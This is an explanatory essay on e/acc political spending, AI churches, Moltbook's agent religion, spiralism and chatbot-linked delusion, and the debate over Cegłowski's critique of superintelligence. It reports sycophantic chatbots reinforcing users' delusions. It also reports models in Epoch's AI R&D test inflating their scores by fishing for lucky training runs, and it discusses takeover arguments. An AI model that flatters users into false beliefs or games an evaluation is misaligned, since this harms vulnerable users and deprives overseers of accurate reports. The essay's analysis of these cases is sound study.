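Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing. Super PACs are US political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

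Leading the Future shares e/acc's main policy and one of its most prominent supporters, so it is a fair test of how much a well-funded campaign for that policy could achieve. It is not an e/acc organisation, however, and its donors could want lighter regulation simply because they own shares in AI companies.

Leading the Future's biggest fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat, where it spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Public First, a rival network with backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

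By then the super PAC was causing trouble inside OpenAI, where several employees gave a total of more than $200,000 to a group opposing it. The Brockmans had promised $50 million and paid half. In a Slack message in June, Brockman told staff that he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time", according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). The message became public at the end of September. Brockman did not rule out donating again in it, and Leading the Future kept the first $25 million. Another founding donor, the investor Ron Conway, regretted giving at all, according to a colleague. The super PAC reported no new donations for the third quarter.

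In the November midterms, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the group's other general-election money went to safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that such spending makes a super PAC's record look better than it is because the candidates were going to win anyway.

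Leading the Future failed to make support for AI regulation look politically dangerous, and it even spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. But the results don't prove that voters punished candidates for taking accelerationist money, since most Republicans whom Public First supported lost too. The columnist Ezra Klein, quoted in Fortune (2023), had predicted that the contempt in this style of futurism would turn people against the politics of growth. Public anger about data centres and a series of incidents with runaway AI agents probably did more than that contempt to turn people against it, but e/acc's memes and the donors' millions didn't prevent the shift.

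### Is it a cult too?

Effective accelerationists expect intelligence and wealth to grow without limit, and some expect humanity's replacement. The movement does not resemble a high-demand group. It has no membership roll, and its founders' authority comes mostly from being funny and widely read. Ordinary supporters give very little. Donors can give millions, but nothing suggests that anyone pressured them to, and Brockman's friends and colleagues seem to have discouraged him from giving.

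The movement does worse on falsifiability. The technocapital singularity has no date, and its believers can describe any outcome, including human extinction, as the will of the universe. The narrower claim that markets will manage AI better than governments could in principle be tested against evidence such as accidents, prices and medical discoveries.

Critics have called e/acc a cult or a religion. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) cites an article about the movement from the news site The Information, headlined "It's a Cult". A critic published by the Genetic Literacy Project described Andreessen's essay as "more a religious catechism" than a manifesto because so many of its sentences begin "We believe". Even an admirer who shared the essay wondered whether the ideology was moving towards "religion status". In September 2026, Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* applied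 the word "cult" to the industry's whole faith in AGI, including the belief that building it quickly is a moral duty.

Nobody seems to have counted accusations of cultism, so it isn't certain that accelerationists receive fewer of them than rationalists do, but they do receive a different kind. Critics of the rationalists can point to group houses, damaged former members and a handful of groups that went badly wrong, whereas critics of e/acc can point only to its rhetoric. Other complaints also fit e/acc better. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* calls both e/acc and effective altruism a thin philosophical veneer over Silicon Valley's usual impulses. Few people need the word "cult" to explain a wish to make money without government interference. Accelerationists also readily use the word themselves, and in 2026 Andreessen called the other side an "apocalypse cult".

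## Churches of AI and spiritual groups formed around chatbots

Members of the movements described so far expect a great deal from future machines, but hardly any worship them. Two other kinds of group come closer to worship. In the first, a founder announces that AI is or will be a god and invites people to join. These churches have drawn many headlines but very few worshippers. The second kind has no founder and seems to have won more believers. It forms when people who spend hours a day talking to a chatbot come to think that it is awake or divine, then look for others who have had the same experience.

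### Way of the Future

In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had co-founded Google's self-driving car programme, registered a religious non-profit in California called Way of the Future. Its purpose was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to improve society by worshipping it. *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* (Valentino, 2024) reports that tax records show no activities, assets, income or spending between 2015 and 2017. The church also had no building, liturgy or website.

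In February 2017 Google sued Uber, Levandowski's new employer, and accused him of downloading 14,000 confidential files. On 16 May Uber threatened to fire him unless he cooperated with the case. The next day he drafted the church's bylaws, under which he would lead it until he resigned or died. He then asked in an interview with the magazine *Wired* what people would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, if not a god. Reporters wondered whether he was sincere or scheming. He had registered the church two years earlier, so the lawsuit can't have been his reason for doing that, but it may explain why he suddenly took an interest in the project again.

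Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and received an 18-month sentence in 2020, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he served any of it. Valentino says the church closed after the pardon. Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021), based on state and federal records, dates the closure slightly earlier, to the end of 2020. The church gave its $175,172, which had been in its bank account since 2017, to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation.

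In late 2023 Levandowski told Bloomberg that he had revived the church and that "a couple thousand people" belonged to it. Valentino looked for them and found only a Reddit group with 342 members, including Valentino. One of the group's weekly prayers came from a collection of AI-generated conversations. The moderator refused an interview because "it tells me not to speak to the press", and said that "it" was not a press team. It is unclear whether Levandowski has anything to do with the group.

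Neither number shows that anyone worshipped. Joining a Reddit group takes one click, and Levandowski offered no evidence for his figure. After the church closed, Buck wondered in *The Way of the Future is now a thing of the past* whether worshipping AI was a dead end, but one church that barely tried to recruit can't settle that question.

The anthropologist Webb Keane worried more about what Levandowski claimed for himself. He told Valentino that a man who appoints himself messenger makes his own voice equivalent to the god's. He also disliked Levandowski's hints that people who opposed the church might end up as the machines' livestock rather than their pets. These would be bad signs in a movement with obedient followers, but Way of the Future never had enough followers for Levandowski to demand anything of them.

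Much less is known about Theta Noir, an art collective that awaits a benevolent superintelligence. *Anden i maskinen* (2026), an article in the Swedish magazine Fokus, lists it with Way of the Future and the Church of Molt as new movements that worship AI as a god. That description fits the Church of Molt poorly, because its supposed believers are computer programs.

### The Church of Molt

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as posting on a website, without step-by-step instructions. In January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a forum like Reddit where only agents were supposed to post. He wanted agents to have somewhere to spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind", according to Michigan Public (2026).

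Crustafarianism appeared the next day. A post announced that the Church of Molt was open and that 63 seats for prophets remained. Its doctrine is a joke about a technical limit of language models. A model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, known as its context window, and loses whatever no longer fits. Crustafarians treat this loss as death. The faithful agent survives it by "molting" like a lobster, shedding stale information and keeping what is true. An agent called RenBot supplied five tenets, three rituals and 32 verses, one of which is "Praise the bug report". The church claims 1,061 adherents on its website, according to New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism*.

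An AI agent's owner wrote on Twitter, "my ai agent built a religion while i slept", according to ForkLog. The owner's display name ended in "/acc", in the style of the effective accelerationists. Elon Musk saw Moltbook as the very early stages of the singularity.

People had a larger part in it than the owner's post suggests. They write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits, as *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains. Roughly 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and a security flaw let anyone post as any of them. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. Agents on Moltbook wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals. An owner who tells it to post something now breaks the rhythm. Li's measure was:

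irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous, 54.8 per cent were under human influence, and the rest were unclear. The account that first posted about Crustafarianism was irregular. After a security breach took the site offline for 44 hours and owners had to log their agents back in, the religion's share of posts fell from 0.51 to 0.18 per cent.

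Timing can suggest that a person intervened, but it can't show who wrote the words, since a chatbot will produce pages of mock scripture from a one-line request. Li's claim that the founding post's absurd humour is a hallmark of human writing is unconvincing for the same reason. The paper also gives two incompatible accounts of the shutdown. In one, the agents under human influence came back first, and in the other, the autonomous agents did.

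*Let There Be Claws* (2026) found several clusters of posts with keywords such as "eternal prompt" and "amen", and concluded that a platform religion had rapidly taken shape. But one busy account can produce a cluster. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) identified several attempts to spread self-propagating ideas on the site, but found no evidence that any had been very successful. Most likely, a person prompted the religion and a language model wrote most of its scripture, so the religion is weak evidence of what AI agents would believe if left alone.

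### How a chatbot comes to seem awake

Nobody has to recruit the second kind of believer. A chatbot writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far, which means that its user's ideas shape what it produces next. Developers also train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. One result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. A long conversation can then develop like this:

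1. The user raises a spiritual idea, or asks whether the chatbot is conscious.
2. The chatbot replies in the same spirit, but more fluently and with praise for the question.
3. The user takes the reply as confirmation and goes further. The earlier exchange is now part of the text that the chatbot is continuing, so its next reply goes further too.
4. If the chatbot has a memory of past chats, the same character returns the next day, knowing the user's name, worries and theories. It now seems to have a life of its own.

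The psychiatrist Tom Pollak (2026) describes a co-creation loop in which the user offers fragments, the chatbot returns them in a more coherent form, and after enough rounds they arrive at ideas that neither would have produced alone. Language models learn from huge quantities of myth, scripture, science fiction and conspiracy theory, so they readily produce talk of cosmic missions and awakening machines.

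Bayes' theorem, the rationalists' rule for updating beliefs, shows why sycophancy misleads people. A chatbot that agrees with nearly everything is about as likely to agree with a false claim as with a true one, so its agreement is almost no evidence that a claim is true. Suppose a user is 5 per cent confident that she has discovered a secret of the universe, or odds of 1 to 19, and thinks the chatbot is three times as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one. If she treats three rounds of agreement as independent evidence, her odds rise to 27 to 19, or 59 per cent, when her confidence should have stayed close to 5 per cent.

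Pollak also thinks these conversations appeal to people for a good reason, which is that following an idea a long way is thrilling. Many users haven't done it for years because their jobs and families left no room for it, and some mistake the pleasure of learning for a revelation. He has a hunch, for which he offers no data, that philosophers and mathematicians may be less susceptible, at least in their own fields, because they already know the feeling.

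### Spiralism

Adele Lopez's LessWrong essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) gives the fullest description of what some users did next. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and repeatedly found the same pattern. It was almost absent before January 2025 and became common at the start of April, nearly always among users of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model.

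The user announced that an AI had "awakened" and introduced it to strangers with a long manifesto in the AI's words. The user and the AI called themselves a "dyad", and the relationship often became romantic. Posts about the user's old interests disappeared, and eventually the AI was writing almost everything on the account. The manifestos constantly mentioned spirals and "recursion", which stood for self-awareness, the unity of AIs and endless growth. Lopez called this quasi-religious outlook spiralism, but wasn't sure whether it was a shared ideology or only a set of similar themes.

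Many dyads campaigned for AI rights, published prompts meant to awaken the same kind of character for other people, or saved a description of their own AI so that it could continue on another company's model. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that about 30 per cent of cases led to a project of this kind. Believers found one another partly because moderators of ordinary forums removed their posts, which led them to set up their own subreddits, chat servers and websites. Some passed messages between their AIs, which mostly affirmed each other's self-awareness. The human partner in a dyad often had the title "Flamebearer".

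Similar doctrines can make a movement look more organised than it is. Lopez noticed that users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts, and took this as a sign that the themes had arisen independently. Papadopoulos and colleagues later found some support for this when they asked various language models to write messages designed to spread among AI agents. Nearly all of the models produced much the same mixture of resonance, consciousness and survival. People who have never met can therefore end up with matching scriptures by using similar software.

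Many people blamed the sudden growth on a notoriously flattering version of GPT-4o released in late April, while users often credited the memory feature released on 10 April. Both came after the growth began, so Lopez suspects an update on 27 March. That is a reasonable inference from the dates, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it against what the update changed.

The essay is good evidence that the pattern exists and that many cases resemble each other. It can't show how common spiralism is, because people who kept their awakened AI private left no public record. Lopez lists heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but had no comparison group of ordinary ChatGPT users. The essay also contains little about what the people involved thought they were doing.

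One reader made that complaint in the comments by imagining Christianity described as an unusual text that infects people and makes them build large halls in which to read it aloud. That description would leave out that Christians believe the text is true. The reader argued that someone who sincerely thinks a sentient being is in trouble might post its manifesto out of kindness, and that misguided altruism isn't parasitism. Lopez replied that a host's good motives don't make a parasite harmless, and that many users were also enjoying an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had encouraged. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, asks what the comparison to parasites predicts.

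The reader has the better explanation of why people spread spiralism. Lopez's term is still useful for describing how an idea can spread because of what it makes people do, whether or not it is true or good for them. This can happen even if the chatbot doesn't want anything. Lopez considers whether these characters have goals of their own, but a model trained on a lot of science fiction about trapped machines could produce the same pleas without having goals.

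### What the clinical cases add

Most of the people Lopez found did not seem to be psychotic, and some seemed no worse off for the experience. Doctors and journalists see the cases that go badly. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes a ChatGPT user who expected to meet a promised partner. A report like this can establish that such cases occur and the order of events, but journalists choose striking cases, and the user's earlier state of mind is hard to reconstruct.

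Chat logs are better evidence of what the software contributed. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis of such logs, in which researchers found that chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusional and even dangerous beliefs. Since everyone in the sample was delusional, the analysis can't show how often the same replies leave other people unharmed. *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes another group's proposal about which design features may feed delusional spirals, but the proposal still needs testing.

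Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that a review of medical records at one large medical centre associated chatbots with worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients. Of those cases, 61 per cent involved a first episode of psychosis. People in a first episode may be especially vulnerable because they have not yet learned to recognise their symptoms. But becoming ill may also lead people to turn to a chatbot, and records alone can't easily separate the two explanations. Cases also go uncounted if no clinician asked about chatbots.

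### How many people are affected

The largest numbers come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimated that, of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis*, so the first group would be about 560,000 people and the second 1.2 million, with some people in both.

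These estimates could be far too high. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to avoid missing real cases, and false alarms can easily outnumber real cases when a condition is rare. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is psychotic or manic, and that the detector catches all of these users but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the rest. It would flag about six people in 10,000, or 0.06 per cent, and five of the six would be well. The estimates could also be too low, because a delusion expressed calmly and articulately may not look like an emergency. Some of the people correctly flagged would also have been ill without ChatGPT, since psychosis occurs in every society.

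None of this measures how many people think a chatbot is divine. A 2026 Pew Research Center survey found that about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, use chatbots for emotional support or advice. That is a far larger group, and most of them surely regard the chatbot as a convenience. The number of spiralists is unknown, but it is probably at least in the hundreds, given how many accounts Lopez examined. Nothing suggests that it is close to OpenAI's totals.

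### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter people less. Many users grieved as though a friend or lover had died, and their protests led the company to bring GPT-4o back within days. Lopez noticed that spiralist activity declined that month and that many accounts began to return to their earlier interests.

Not all the protesters were spiralists. Pollak observes that the same qualities that made GPT-4o destabilising for a few people made it good company for many more. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model* mentions that during the campaign, which became known as Keep4o, users sent OpenAI staff death threats in the model's own words. The author wrote the essay with AI assistance, and such a serious claim needs a better source.

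OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 gave over 25 per cent fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. In October OpenAI announced further changes, made with the help of more than 170 clinicians. It instructed ChatGPT not to affirm ungrounded beliefs that might be connected with distress, and to encourage relationships with other people. ChatGPT also suggested breaks during long sessions, and OpenAI moved sensitive conversations to safer models. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, clinicians counted 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o.

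This is a real improvement if the figures are right, but OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and published the results. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The company also has a commercial reason to be cautious about making its models less warm, having seen how customers reacted when it withdrew a warmer one.

### A rumour about Anthropic

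In September 2026 an unverified rumour spread that some engineers at Anthropic worship Claude, the company's chatbot. Tangermann's (2026) headline, *Cult of Anthropic Insiders Rumored to Be Worshipping Claude as a God*, suggests an organised group. But Tangermann's source is a column in *The Spectator* by Sean Thomas, who was repeating Silicon Valley gossip and qualified it with "if true". The story includes no named witness and no description of the worship, and "worship" may mean only that some engineers admire their own product too much. Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly.

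### Would scholars call any of this a religion?

In *The Guru in Your Pocket*, Shipley (2026), who studies new religious movements, argues that using AI isn't currently a religion, because it has no shared creed, congregation or membership and most users don't regard it as a religious experience. But Shipley doesn't think a checklist of such features can settle the matter, and prefers to ask what people do with the technology and how it gains authority over them.

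The groups with more of the formal features of a religion do not have more committed human followers. The Church of Molt has scripture, rituals and an account of death, so New Humanist says it fits the usual idea of a religion as a set of beliefs and practices, though it has no real moral code and perhaps nobody with an inner life to practise it. Way of the Future had legal recognition and a founder, but no liturgy. Spiralism has no legal existence, but it is the only one of the three with many people who have visibly rearranged their lives around it.

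Shipley explains its appeal using the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charismatic authority, which rests on followers' belief that a leader has exceptional qualities. Followers of a human prophet recognise those qualities together, but chatbot users come to see them individually, because the chatbot remembers what each person said and answers at once. Levandowski had anticipated this appeal when he promised that people would be able to talk to God and "know that it's listening".

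Members of an ordinary church can compare notes, argue about their beliefs, catch the preacher in a contradiction, bring food when somebody is ill, or leave together. A user who receives a revelation alone from a sycophantic chatbot has no fellow believers, and is isolated in much the way that Brennan thought dangerous in the rationalist groups. Pollak calls this a bubble of two. He adds that psychiatrists usually judge a belief delusional partly by whether it is out of keeping with the believer's community, which is difficult when the community is one person and a machine. He doubts that society will break up into such pairs, though, and admits that much of his essay is speculation.

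Isolation also protects spiralists from some familiar abuses, since no leader takes their wages or orders them to leave their spouses. Spiralism is therefore not a high-demand group in the usual sense, even when it takes up most of someone's day. Its claims are also easier to disprove than predictions of a distant singularity. Lopez found that people most often recovered when the chatbot produced a falsehood too blatant to excuse. And a company with no interest in the faith can change or withdraw the chatbot overnight, as OpenAI did.

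Pollak is more worried about what happens when human leaders return. He expects spiritual influencers to sell chatbots that imitate them, and says something close to this has already happened. Followers of earlier gurus might wait months in an ashram to glimpse their teacher, but a follower with such a chatbot could consult it alone at three in the morning. The chatbot could also tell thousands of people at once to cut themselves off from their families.

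## Maciej Cegłowski's argument that superintelligence is a religion

In *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a 2016 talk at a conference in Zagreb, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski argued that people who fear superintelligence have a religion. Spiralists and members of AI churches say openly that a machine is sacred, but most of the people Cegłowski described would find that absurd. His main target was Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, whose argument had persuaded Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many Silicon Valley investors.

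### The bomb and the atmosphere

Cegłowski began with a question from 1945, when American physicists were preparing to test the atomic bomb. The air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse into magnesium and a helium nucleus (α), releasing a lot of energy:

¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ²⁴Mg + α + 17.7 MeV

Someone asked whether the bomb could start this reaction and whether the reaction would then sustain itself until the atmosphere had burned. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety.

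Cegłowski accepted that machine intelligence raises a similar worry about a runaway reaction. He said the physicists could trust their answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly simple and well understood. Nobody has comparable laws for minds, which is an equally good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom and confident reassurance. The physicists also settled the question by calculating, and the resemblance between a burning sky and the Book of Revelation would not have helped them answer it.

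### The six premises

Cegłowski thought that Bostrom's argument needed six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, arrangement of matter, so in principle a machine could do what it does.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law limits intelligence to the human level.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
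5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, and could redesign itself without a human-length education.
6. Whatever its goals were, it would want to improve itself, and would do so repeatedly.

The result is Good's intelligence explosion, which Cegłowski illustrated with a story about a robot whose designers are teaching it to tell jokes. One weekend it starts rewriting itself to be funnier. By Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human, and everyone who talks to it dies laughing. He said he was telling the story to vaccinate his audience against the argument.

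The six premises lead to disaster only if the AI also has goals that are bad for people and enough power over them to achieve those goals. Cegłowski attacked both claims. In *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, written for Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, Matthew Gray (2017) also corrected the sixth premise, writing that Bostrom says only that self-improvement, where feasible, would be a useful step towards many goals. In 2024 the podcaster Liron Shapira, who thinks AI will probably cause human extinction, recorded a point-by-point response to the talk.

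### Two ways to judge a strange idea

Cegłowski imagined people in funny robes coming to the door to announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. On the "inside view", you ask for their evidence and judge their arguments. On the "outside view", you notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and conclude they belong to a cult, even if you can't refute their arguments.

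Cegłowski had a personal reason for wanting the second method. In his twenties, he listened to a late-night conspiracy radio show while driving home through the forests of Vermont, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He concluded that he was very easy to persuade. He found the same idea in an essay by the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that he believed each crackpot history he read until he read the next one. Cegłowski thought that people like this should sometimes reject an argument they can't answer, and that believers in superintelligence, many of them "freakishly smart", were especially good at producing such arguments.

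### The inside arguments

Cegłowski's most basic objection was that nobody has defined intelligence. It can mean reasoning like a human, designing AI, understanding people or predicting the future. If it isn't a single quantity, there may be nothing to maximise. Human intelligence might even involve a trade-off, in which a mind much cleverer than ours would be crippled by despair. Gray replied that the argument doesn't depend on the word "intelligence". The abilities that let people build submarines and particle accelerators evolved for other purposes, so some problem-solving abilities must be very general, and a machine could have them to a greater degree.

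Cegłowski's best-known objection is that intelligence gives only limited power over the physical world. In one of his examples, Stephen Hawking wants to put his cat in a carrier. He understands far more than the cat does, but he can't talk it into going in. An AI on a server would have no body, so it would have to persuade people to act for it. Even a body might not help much. Einstein would have had to wrestle his cat into the carrier like anyone else, and in the 1930s Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to massacre a population of emus because the birds scattered.

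Gray answered that people are much easier to influence than cats, because they understand language and act on abstract ideas. A program with an internet connection could trade shares, rent computers or hire someone to catch the cat. One battle is also not a fair test, because the more intelligent side learns. People used to fight rats with clubs and now use traps, poison and birth control. Shapira (2025), in *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering*, rejected a similar objection by the engineer Bryan Cantrill, who thinks that physical engineering depends on teamwork, character and resilience. Shapira "completely" disagreed that such work is too complex for any AI to do better than human teams.

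Cegłowski makes the point better with *Gilligan's Island*, an American comedy about castaways who include a brilliant professor but can't build a boat. If you stranded Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, he said, it would be centuries before they could make microchips again, because much of what looks like individual intelligence belongs to a civilisation. Gray replied that an AI could run as many copies of itself as its hardware allowed, share each new insight among them at once, and start with everything humanity has written down. This would give the island enough experts, but they would still have no chip factory.

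Some believers have exaggerated what thought alone can do. In an exchange at Understanding AI, a reader cites Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity as a hypothesis. Even if it did, it would still need observations to test the hypothesis, just as astronomers had to wait for an eclipse to test Einstein's theory.

Cegłowski's third main objection was to the idea that an AI could repeatedly improve itself. He pointed out that he could not find the part of his brain that was good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he was the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived. Artificial minds might be as interconnected as brains. The AI that worked in 2016 consisted of fairly simple neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, and the only way to improve a finished network was to train it again. He also thought an AI would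 need a long childhood among people, possibly lasting decades.

Gray pointed out that, unlike a surgeon, a program that finds a faster way to do its calculations can patch itself and restart, or build a successor. He also addressed childhood by estimating how much experience a system could gain from medical records. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years has had 100,000 consultations. Gray estimated that Britain's National Health Service handles that many in 3.6 hours, so a system trained on one year of its records would have the equivalent of fifty thousand years of experience.

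Cegłowski and Gray also disagreed about goals. Cegłowski expected complex minds to have complex motives, and thought a machine built to make paper clips would be more likely to write poems about them than to turn people into them. He gave the example of his smartest roommate, who spent his time playing *World of Warcraft*. Gray countered that a company can plan elaborately in pursuit of one simple goal, increasing its own value. The roommate is good evidence that intelligence doesn't require ambition, but few customers would pay for an AI without ambition.

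One of Cegłowski's inside arguments works against his own conclusion. He argued that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of designing a perfectly moral machine on the first attempt. Gray agreed and took this as a reason to look for designs that tolerate mistakes. If the premises about power and self-improvement are right, human incompetence makes the danger greater.

### The inside arguments after ten years

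Cegłowski described the AI of 2016 accurately, but he underestimated what more data and larger networks would achieve. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP (computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. The next day OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimisation. These systems have not been crippled by despair, and however intelligence is defined, they have enough of it to do mathematics that had defeated experts for decades.

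They also did it without a long childhood. Progress is so fast that AI companies released new leading models while researchers at Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, were still writing up a test of the previous ones.

Software shows the same trend. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives the figures as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026. The length has therefore doubled roughly every four or five months. In November a METR team reported that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and had become harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

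These results have also overtaken some newer objections. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations, and that talk of self-improving AI was a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand" (Newport, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*). His claim about coding is now plainly out of date. By September his objection had changed. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) argued that superintelligence still needs many key technical innovations, that larger language models won't be enough, and that the companies avoid the problem by assuming their models will solve it.

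Epoch AI tested something close to that assumption by asking two models to invent a way of training AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, no internet access, and a strong existing method to improve on. The models had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

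GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35 per cent of the human method's gain, and only 15 per cent after Epoch allowed for how much its method slowed down training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from lucky ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above its true level. According to their work records, both models had identified that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

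The human paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, but they still did not fully solve the task. So carrying out a good idea was an obstacle, as well as thinking of one. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they add that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. The test is limited because it used a single invention, and its standard was demanding: most human research projects don't produce a published success either.

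AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies in which agents did all the engineering for an unpublished research project, but the project's human authors rejected the results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models scored 65 per cent on average on some of Epoch's staff tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. A month later Hong (2026) tested six models, including two newer leading ones, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. These results support Cegłowski's view that intelligence isn't one quantity, since a machine can settle a problem open since the 1970s and still fall short at office work. They give less support to his conclusion, because a machine could be dangerous without being good at everything.

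The objection to self-improvement is therefore weaker than it was in 2016, but it hasn't failed. AI does not need to operate on its own brain, because it can write code and run experiments for the next model. What matters is how much each round of improvement helps the next. Suppose the first round brings a gain of *g*, and each later round brings *r* times the gain of the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the total levels off:

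total gain = *g* ÷ (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, all the later rounds together add only as much as the first. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains never level off. AI already helps with AI research, so *r* is above zero. Epoch's test suggests that models are still poor at one important part of that research, but it doesn't measure *r*.

The cat argument has lost much of its force because chatbots with no bodies led the spiralists to publish manifestos, found online communities and campaign for AI rights, which Cegłowski did not foresee. Nothing suggests that the chatbots planned this, and most users did no such thing, but text alone can clearly influence some people more than Hawking could influence his cat. The chip factory argument holds up better. AI's success in mathematics is little evidence of how fast it could build anything, because proofs need no laboratory and a computer can check them.

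This evidence does little to settle the dispute about goals. Epoch's models pursued a high score in a way they had identified as misleading, which fits Gray's view that a capable system can still behave badly. But Epoch couldn't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, and trying for a lucky result is very different from wanting to conquer the world.

No one has produced a theory of consciousness. Cegłowski compared our understanding of the mind to alchemy, whose practitioners experimented diligently but lacked the concepts they needed. Engineers have built very capable machines despite this ignorance. The comparison is also awkward for a sceptic, because scientists did eventually learn to turn one element into another and, as he said himself, used the discovery to make a metal that can blow up a city.

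### The outside arguments

Cegłowski said that even people who accepted Bostrom's premises should hesitate because of what the belief does to people. His first complaint was grandiosity. Bostrom had written that if each future life's happiness were a single teardrop, the tears could fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. Numbers that large stay enormous even when multiplied by a tiny probability. If the future could contain a trillion trillion people, a one in a trillion chance of saving them would be worth a trillion lives on average, more than a hundred times the number now alive. Malaria and war look unimportant by comparison. Cegłowski had heard similar reasoning under communism, when the promise of a perfect world was the excuse for everything being broken.

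This is a serious objection to anyone who relies on such sums, but concern about AI doesn't require them. A 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone alive today would be alarming without counting any future people. Many rationalists think the risk is much higher, though critics can dispute their estimates.

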